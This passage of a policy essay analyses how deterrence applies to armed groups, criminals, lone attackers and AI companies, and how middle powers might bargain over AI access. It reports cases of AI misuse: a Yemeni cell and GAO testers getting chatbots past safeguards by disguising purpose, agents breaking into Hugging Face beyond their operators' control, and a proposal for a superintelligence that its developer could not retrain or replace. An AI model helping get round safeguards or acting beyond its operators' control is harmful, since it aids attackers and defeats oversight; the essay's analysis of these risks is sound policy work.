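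Control over supplies combines differently from nuclear forces. If advanced chips require Dutch machines, Taiwanese factories and South Korean memory, one country could stop production by refusing to sell. It would want partners mainly to share the burden of any retaliation and to stop others from selling a substitute. An embargo would work slowly, because a great power could keep using the chips it already had. It might restrain that power over several years but would do little against a recursion that took months.

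The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argues that a coalition controlling advanced chips, chip factories and cloud computing could prevent superintelligence without every country joining. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares this to former enemies forming a military alliance against an urgent common threat. But under MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the United States and China would lead the coalition and bring in or suppress other developers. Such a coalition would be much stronger than an alliance of middle powers, but it would mostly deter smaller states.

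### Depending on a great power's AI

Most smaller states already rely on American or Chinese models, and many also rely on American military protection. They can ally with one great power and hope that it will respect their independence after it wins the AI race. Forethought, a research group, wants middle powers to bargain for firmer assurances. It argues that because the United States needs their chips, equipment and diplomatic support to compete with China, they should demand access to frontier AI on the same commercial terms as American companies. Cutting them off would hurt the United States more if they also hosted data centres, bought shares in AI companies and used American AI widely.

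If the United States still refused, Forethought proposes that the middle powers threaten to sell chips and chip-making equipment to China instead. Waltz observed that dependence is hardest to escape when a country cannot turn to another great power, and the threat is meant to give the middle powers that alternative. Taiwan has the most to withhold because it makes almost all the advanced chips, but its threat would be the least credible because it relies on the United States for protection against China. The threat would also intensify the race that other middle-power proposals try to stop, since it works only while the United States fears losing to China.

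Open-weight models are a less drastic alternative. They are only months behind the best closed models, and many are Chinese, so a country can already use Chinese AI without changing sides or asking anyone's permission. A delay of a few months hardly matters for most businesses and public services, but it matters more for a country defending itself against an enemy with the newest model. Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, recommends that middle powers build partnerships around complementary strengths because they cannot achieve complete independence. Such partnerships would make any one supplier less able to dictate terms, though they would not give these countries a frontier model.

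Forethought also suggests that middle powers could eventually ask for kill switches on American data centres, to use if the United States withdrew their access. The United States would be more likely to keep its word if it risked losing its data centres. But each additional government with a switch increases the risk that one is used by mistake, as in the calculation for sabotage. As a fallback, Forethought suggests a superintelligence designed to refuse to attack other countries or interfere with their sovereignty. This would be binding only if the United States could not retrain or replace the system, even by force. Forethought admits that this might seem insane to Americans, and that middle powers will have less influence over the design the longer they wait.

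A small state that already has nuclear weapons is in a stronger position. It is dangerous to invade, and Fearon argues in Perry World House's collection that it could resist coercion over its vital interests even without AGI. If he is right, governments without nuclear weapons may decide that the bomb would protect them more cheaply and reliably than AI. Governments with a small arsenal may start to doubt that it would survive an attack. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that automated launch decisions might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. Automation might keep their deterrent credible, but at the risk of an accidental war.

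## Armed groups, criminals and companies

Someone who attacks with an AI model on a laptop can be harder to deter than a state, because he may have no cities, economy or army for the victim to hit in return. He may also be hard to find, or expect to die in the attack. Punishment deters some non-state actors, but they vary more than states do. They include militias that govern millions of people, gangs that want money, individuals who want to kill strangers, and the companies that own the most capable AI in the world.

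### What an attacker stands to lose

As in the port example, punishment deters an attacker when its probability times its harm (p × C) exceeds the attacker's gain (G). Suppose three attackers each expect to gain 30.

- A militia governs a port, so its enemies know where it is. It puts the chance of retaliation at 0.6, and losing the port would cost it 100. The expected punishment is 60 and it holds back.
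- A criminal gang would also lose 100 if the police arrested its members, but it lives in a country that will not hand them over. It puts the chance at 0.02, so the expected punishment is 2.
- A lone attacker who means to die is 90% sure that the police will identify him, but they can do little to him by then. If C is 5, the expected punishment is 4.5.

A government could deter the gang by raising p, the probability of punishment, for example by persuading the country that hosts it to make arrests. This would not deter the lone attacker, because he would lose only 5 even if punishment were certain.

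If a group has a sponsor, a government can threaten the sponsor as well. Libya handed over two suspects in the 1988 Lockerbie airliner bombing after seven years of United Nations sanctions, which suggests that such pressure can work, though slowly. Assurance matters too, because a government that has sworn to destroy a group regardless of how the group behaves has little left to threaten it with.

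| | What it can lose | Whether a government can find it | Whom else a government can press |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armed group that governs territory | Land, revenue, leaders, supporters | Usually | Its state sponsor |
| Criminal gang | Money and freedom | Slowly, and often across a border | The country that shelters it, firms that move its money |
| Lone attacker | Often nothing he still values | Often only after the attack | Sellers of materials, AI companies |
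| AI company | Assets, customers, its executives' freedom | At once | Investors, insurers, suppliers |

### Armed groups

The Houthis, who govern northern Yemen with Iranian support, are a good test of how well punishment deters armed groups. In spring 2025 the United States bombed them for about seven weeks, and in May they agreed through Omani mediators to stop attacking American ships. But the bombing did little to protect anyone else. The Houthis kept firing missiles at Israel, and in July they sank two merchant ships in the Red Sea.

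Northern Yemen is also the setting of a case in Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, which covers misuse the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to Zee News' *Inside the Anthropic report*, a weapons engineering cell used Claude to write guidance software for three programmes: a guided rocket, a ballistic missile meant to fly more than 2,000 kilometres, and a set of other missiles, including a hypersonic design. Anthropic did not name the group, but its description fits the Houthis.

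The cell test-fired a guided rocket, but the test apparently failed, and within hours its members were asking Claude what had gone wrong. Anthropic found no evidence that they had fielded a working weapon (SecurityWeek, *Users in Houthi-Held Yemen Tried to Develop Advanced Weapons With AI*, 2026). Claude refused many of their requests, but they got others past the safeguards by hiding what the work was for. Anthropic then banned the accounts. The ban may only have slowed the cell down, because it had already built simulation software that runs without Claude (Bernard, *Anthropic reveals Yemenis vibecoding ballistic-missile guidance*, 2026).

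The Houthis have already fired ballistic missiles at Israel, so if the cell was theirs, a range of 2,000 kilometres would not have been new to them. The more important change may be to their relations with Iran. Anthropic says the cell used Claude in place of human software engineers, and a sponsor has less control over a group that can replace foreign experts with a subscription. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a sceptical analysis from July 2026, expects sponsors to hold back, because they generally prefer limited attacks that they can deny and may not want a client to develop capabilities they did not foresee. But a sponsor's caution restrains a group only while the group depends on that sponsor, and anyone can rent a commercial model or download an open one. Missiles still need motors, fuel and electronics, so Iran would keep some of its influence.

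The most detailed evidence about an armed group's everyday use of AI comes from northeast Nigeria. Antonia Juelich, a researcher affiliated with Cambridge University, held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram's two main factions, one of which belongs to Islamic State. HSToday's summary of her findings, *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, reports that both factions used AI to plan attacks, solve problems with weapons, keep their operations secret and review missions. Juelich told AFP that the groups had set up AI units and organized training, according to eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*. One former fighter recalled foreign trainers using a projector to show the leaders how a chatbot worked.

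In *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, Juelich (2026) recounts that her interviewees said Boko Haram began using AI years ago. AI mostly helped the group with the kind of war it was already fighting. A former commander described using it to learn how to jump trenches on motorcycles. Some interviewees said the group had once considered mass-casualty weapons, but Juelich concludes that its use of AI "remains conventional", in a passage quoted in The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*.

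The interviews are strong evidence that the groups used AI but weak evidence of how much it helped. They rely on the memories of 27 people who had left the groups, and there is no way to test which attacks would have failed without a chatbot. Juelich held the interviews in summer 2025 and early 2026, so they provide no evidence about later models.

The Nigerian army has fought Boko Haram since 2009, so it can hardly deter the group by threatening war. A threat aimed at preventing the use of one particular kind of weapon is more likely to work, because even a group at war has something to lose if a biological attack would bring in foreign armies or turn its own supporters against it. CSIS notes that even Islamic State has constituents it would not want to harm in large numbers. This kind of deterrence does not prevent ordinary violence, including violence that AI makes more efficient.

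### Criminals

Criminals want to stay alive, free and able to spend what they steal. Cyber gangs protect themselves by living where the police leave them alone. They also depend on governments not caring enough to come after them, which gives them a reason to avoid very damaging attacks.

In 2021 a ransomware gang called DarkSide broke into Colonial Pipeline, and the company shut down the largest fuel pipeline on the American East Coast for several days. The gang quickly said it wanted money, not trouble, and promised to check its partners' targets in future. It soon lost control of its servers and closed, and American officials recovered about half of the ransom, but ransomware attacks continued. The threat of a serious response seems to limit how large an attack gangs will risk much more than how often they attack.

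AI could upset this arrangement because a criminal who gives an agent a general goal may not control how much damage it does. OpenAI has far better engineers than most gangs, yet it did not control the agents that broke into Hugging Face. If a gang meant to steal from one hospital but its agent shut down forty, the gang would have crossed a line it had meant not to cross.

AI also lets criminals take on more than they could alone. The Straits Times' *How runaway AI agents could pose an existential threat to humanity* relays an account by the security company Check Point of an attack on nine Mexican government agencies between December 2025 and February 2026. The attacker assigned tasks to Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and let them work out the steps in between. The attack exposed some 400 million tax, civil registry, vehicle, patient and electoral records, or roughly three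 for every person in Mexico. Check Point sells protection against such attacks, and its account does not establish how much a skilled person could have done without AI. But the attacker relied partly on an older model, GPT-4.1, which came out in early 2025 and was well behind the frontier by the time of the attack.

Anthropic's September report describes another group, whose members spoke Chinese and targeted about 50 organizations around the world. A lead AI agent divided each job among other agents, which found more than a dozen previously unknown flaws in network equipment within a month. The fact that the members spoke Chinese doesn't show whether they worked for themselves or for a government, so the victims would have had trouble deciding whether to seek arrests or a diplomatic protest.

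Cheaper labour also weakens deterrence by denial. Suppose breaking into a company costs 10 in labour, succeeds 5% of the time and brings in 100. The expected return is only 5, so a sensible criminal doesn't try. If AI cuts the labour cost to 1, the same attack makes an average profit of 4. To deter the same criminals as before, the company then has to reduce the chance of success from 5% to below 1%.

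### Lone attackers

Someone acting alone has no territory or sponsor to retaliate against, and may not care what happens to him afterwards, so governments have mostly relied on finding such people before they attack. According to *AI and Bomb Plots*, a technical report from the research organization GovAI, AI could make a plotter more skilled, and could make him harder to detect by advising him on secrecy or sparing him the need to ask other people for help.

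Replacing accomplices with AI can also greatly reduce a plotter's risk of exposure. Suppose he needs help from six people, each with a 10% chance of exposing him, perhaps because one of them is an informant. The chance that someone exposes him is about 47%. If a chatbot replaces four of the six, it falls to 19%. If there is also a 30% chance that the company running the chatbot notices him and tells the police, the total rises to 43%, almost as high as before. An open-weight model on his own computer would avoid that added risk and keep the total at 19%.

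It is doubtful that companies would notice him. In spring 2026, investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, covertly tested the four most-used chatbots. They randomly assigned two to help plan a bombing meant to kill many people and two to help plan an attack on the electrical grid. GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026), which became public in November, reports that all four tests set off safeguards, but the investigators got round them every time and had usable information in under 12 hours. One company suspended an investigator's account, but only after the testing ended. Two others removed parts of the conversations, and GAO could not tell whether this was a safety measure or a fault, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks*.

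Kevin Walsh of GAO concluded that the chatbots "are not fully in the control of the companies that are operating them", according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*. The tests support his conclusion but do not establish how much more dangerous a chatbot makes a user. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* notes that the investigators also used outside sources and their own experience to assemble the plans, and that GAO agreed there were too few trials for statistical significance. Anthropic objected that GAO had not compared the chatbots with an ordinary internet search, and GAO agreed that such a comparison would be useful.

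Some of the details were also wrong. One plan was set for a date when the event it relied on was not taking place. Investigators who visited the sites found that one map had roads in the wrong place and that another plan did not account for high walls, according to WFTV's *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* and IBTimes UK. OpenAI later repeated the requests behind 325 of the responses with its newer GPT-6 Astra and said the model generally refused more of them. Nobody outside the company has verified this.

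Better monitoring would help, but so few users are planning attacks that even an accurate filter would flag mostly innocent people. Suppose a company has 100 million users and 100 of them are plotters. A filter that catches 99% of plotters and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else would report 99 plotters and about 100,000 innocent people. Someone would have to review them all, and police who trusted the filter would mostly investigate people such as novelists and worried students. CSIS warns that surveillance built for counterterrorism could grow into political monitoring.

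### Bombings and mass-casualty weapons

Most of the evidence so far concerns people using AI to help with violence they could already commit. By CSIS's count, guns and several kinds of bomb account for over 80% of terrorist attacks in the past decade, and AI can make these weapons somewhat more effective. The strategic question is whether AI makes it possible for groups to kill thousands of people with a disease when they could not have done so before.

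CSIS thinks that most terrorist groups will not try, because they work under pressure, a failed experiment can expose the whole organization, and simple weapons already give them the fear and publicity they want. It expects AI to matter most in propaganda, recruitment, fraud and routine support, and to make less skilled attackers modestly more competent. Juelich found that Boko Haram adopted tools already on sale and used them for familiar purposes, as CSIS would predict, but used them in combat more systematically than CSIS's emphasis on propaganda suggests. Clara Broekaert and Colin Clarke take a middle position in an essay for the Hudson Institute. They think tools that make planning easier are especially useful to decentralized movements such as al-Qaeda, but they also reject what they call the narrative of pandemonium.

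The exceptions are people who want mass death for its own sake. CSIS considers cults and nihilistic individuals the larger danger because they have no constituents to lose. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to develop biological weapons in the 1990s. Despite having money and many trained scientists, it achieved only limited weaponization and instead used a chemical to kill people in the Tokyo subway. The person who posted anthrax to American politicians and journalists in 2001 killed five people, and the FBI took almost seven years to name the army scientist it believed responsible. It helped investigators that few people had the necessary skill and access. If AI gives more people the skill, investigators will have to rely more on finding out who had access.

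Laboratory skill may not spread as easily as knowledge. RAND judged in 2025 that turning a chatbot's advice into a biological weapon would still take expertise and practical laboratory work. A randomized trial with 153 novices tested how much mid-2025 models help with that kind of work. It found no significant difference on its main measure between novices with the models and those without.

This is the best available evidence that practical skill still holds beginners back, but it doesn't show that AI made no difference. When few people succeed at a hard task, a trial of this size can easily miss a real effect. If 5% of one group had finished and 10% of the other, that would be about four people against eight, a gap that could well be chance. Models have also improved a great deal since mid-2025. Novices may not be the right people to worry about, since Anthropic's September report also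 describes trained researchers who used Claude for questionable experiments on dangerous viruses. Some of these researchers tried to disguise the purpose of their work.

Deterrence is particularly hard here because it has to work on nearly everyone. Suppose 1,000 people want to cause mass death and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of succeeding in a given year. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 1% a year. If AI raised each person's chance to 1 in 10,000, each would still look harmless, but the chance that at least one succeeds would rise to almost 10%. Deterring 900 of them would bring it back to about 1%, but people who want the world to end are the hardest to deter with threats.

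The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (October 2026) takes the opposite starting point from CSIS. It treats a major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical attack as credible and examines which mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments might contribute to one. It ends with two hypothetical scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions about how the first such attack may occur. Juelich co-wrote it, so it shouldn't count as independent support for her study.

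Predictions about how the first attack will happen are hard to test before there is one. Ten years without an attack would not disprove them. It would seem to support CSIS's forecast of gradual change, though a later attack could still prove that forecast wrong. The two analyses partly agree, since CSIS also says that small probabilities of catastrophe justify constant vigilance. The main difference is that CSIS studies what terrorists want and can do, which is a good guide to how often they will try, while the pre-mortem studies the people whose mistakes would let an attempt succeed. The pre-mortem's focus may be more useful for deterrence, because developers and distributors can be found, have assets to lose and take legal advice, so penalties can influence them even when nothing will influence the attacker.

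### AI companies

Private companies own the strongest AI systems, and a government can easily find those companies. It can fine a company, arrest its executives or cut off the power to its data centres. It can also send inspectors into its own companies by law, which it cannot do with foreign states. A company would therefore have strong reasons not to use a model like Astra to attack a country.

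That depends on the government remaining stronger than the company. If a company built superintelligence on its own, it might gain a decisive strategic advantage over its home government as well as over foreign ones, and the threat of prosecution would then do little to deter it. The government would have to act while the company was still building the system. MAIM's supporters describe the same problem between states, but a government has better information about a domestic company than about a foreign state, and acting against the company carries far less risk of war.

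Carelessness is the more immediate danger, and the usual remedy is liability. If a company has to pay for the harm its product does, it has a reason to prevent that harm. But it cannot pay more than it owns. Suppose a disaster would do harm worth 1,000, the company is worth 100, and a precaution costing 3 would cut the chance of disaster from 2% to 1%. The precaution would save the public 10 on average but the company only 1, because bankruptcy limits its loss to 100. Since the company would spend 3 to save 1, it does without the precaution.

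Liability therefore works for fraud, data theft and smaller attacks, but not for catastrophes. Requiring full insurance would correct the company's incentives in the example, because an insurer would charge about 20 without the precaution and 10 with it, but no insurer could cover a large enough disaster. The United States faced the same problem with nuclear power. In 1957 it capped what an operator would owe after an accident, and it relied on licences and inspections to make operators careful. A similar system for AI would punish a company for skipping a required precaution, before anyone was hurt.

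Companies also have political reasons to be careful. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) warns them that a major AI-enabled attack could lead to heavy-handed regulation, including rules on safety filters and limits on distributing models. It urges them to take conventional attacks about as seriously as chemical, biological and nuclear ones. After the GAO tests, Senator Maggie Hassan, the incoming chair of the Senate Homeland Security Committee, promised early hearings on AI risks. But the assurance problem also weakens the threat of regulation. New rules would fall on careful and careless companies alike, and a company that expects to suffer for a rival's mistake gains less from avoiding its own.

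A government may also be reluctant to carry out its threats. The same article warns that strict regulation would help China, and officials who share that concern will hesitate to cripple a leading American company over an accident. In the earlier formula, C is very large for an AI company, but p may be small.

The government also doesn't test for every kind of misuse that it might want to punish. *Guardrails Under Test*, an article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, notes that American agreements for testing models before release cover cyber, biological and chemical misuse. There seem to be no plans to measure systematically how models respond to requests for help with a terrorist attack. Most of the attacks that GAO's investigators planned fell into that gap.

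### What can replace punishment

When governments cannot punish attackers, they have to rely on denial or reduce what attackers gain from a successful attack. They can also put pressure on people the attackers depend on.

| Measure | Whom it reaches best | What open-weight models do to it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards in commercial models | Lone attackers and unskilled criminals | Defeat it, since users can remove safeguards |
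| Checks on buyers of dangerous materials | Lone attackers and small groups | Very little |
| Patching | Criminals and other hackers | Leave less time to install a fix |
| Pressure on sponsors | Armed groups | Weaken it, since groups need fewer foreign experts |
| Pressure on suppliers | Criminals, and groups that rent AI | Defeat it for AI services, but not for money or parts |
| Liability | AI companies | Make it hard to apply after release, above all to foreign developers |
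| Recovery | Extortionists and anyone seeking disruption | Nothing |

Safeguards stop people who give up easily, and they make everyone else leave traces. The Yemeni cell had to disguise its work, and Anthropic still found it. But GAO has noted that defences against the malicious use of AI require continuous development and significant resources, which a small developer may not have.

None of this applies to a model that someone has already downloaded. In May 2026 the website Hugging Face alone hosted 368,944 text-generating models, by CSIS's count, many of them from independent developers with little incentive to add safeguards. According to an essay in War on the Rocks, freely available models are likely to create many of the smaller-scale risks, partly because they get less scrutiny than the leading companies' products. A government can press websites to remove the most dangerous models,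 which would keep casual users from getting them, but copies would survive elsewhere.

Checks on materials remain more effective, because a better chatbot still cannot supply explosives or DNA. Many countries already restrict the sale of chemicals that people use to make bombs, and some DNA suppliers check what customers order. These checks apply to a lone attacker whichever model he uses, even if the threat of prison does not deter him. But they need nearly every seller to take part. If nine sellers in ten check their customers, a determined attacker will look for the tenth. A state sponsor can also bypass the checks by supplying a group directly.

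Patching also makes break-ins more expensive for any attacker, which is useful when victims cannot tell a gang from a foreign intelligence service. In the earlier example, AI had made attacks with a 5% chance of success profitable, and prompt patching is probably the cheapest way to bring that chance below 1%. It will help hospitals and power stations least, because their old equipment may go without fixes for years.

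Pressure on sponsors works best against groups like the Houthis, and it is better at limiting the supply of weapons parts than of software. Criminals can depend more on other kinds of suppliers. A ransomware gang has to turn its ransom into money it can spend, so governments can press currency exchanges not to convert it. AI companies are suppliers too, and closing an account is easy for them. Anthropic's bans would have had more effect if the Yemeni cell had not already built its own tools.

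Recovery reduces what the attacker gains. A company that can restore its systems from backups within a day has little reason to pay a ransom. If only a tenth of victims pay, a gang's expected income is a tenth of what it would be if they all paid. But backups cannot undo the theft of information, such as the 400 million records stolen from Mexico. A militia that wants to paralyse a city has less reason to attack its power grid if engineers can restore power manually within hours.

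Recovery does very little to deter a nihilist who wants people to die. Its purpose is to limit deaths through early detection of outbreaks, stocks of protective equipment and rapid vaccine production. These preparations work just as well if the attacker used an open-weight model or is never identified.
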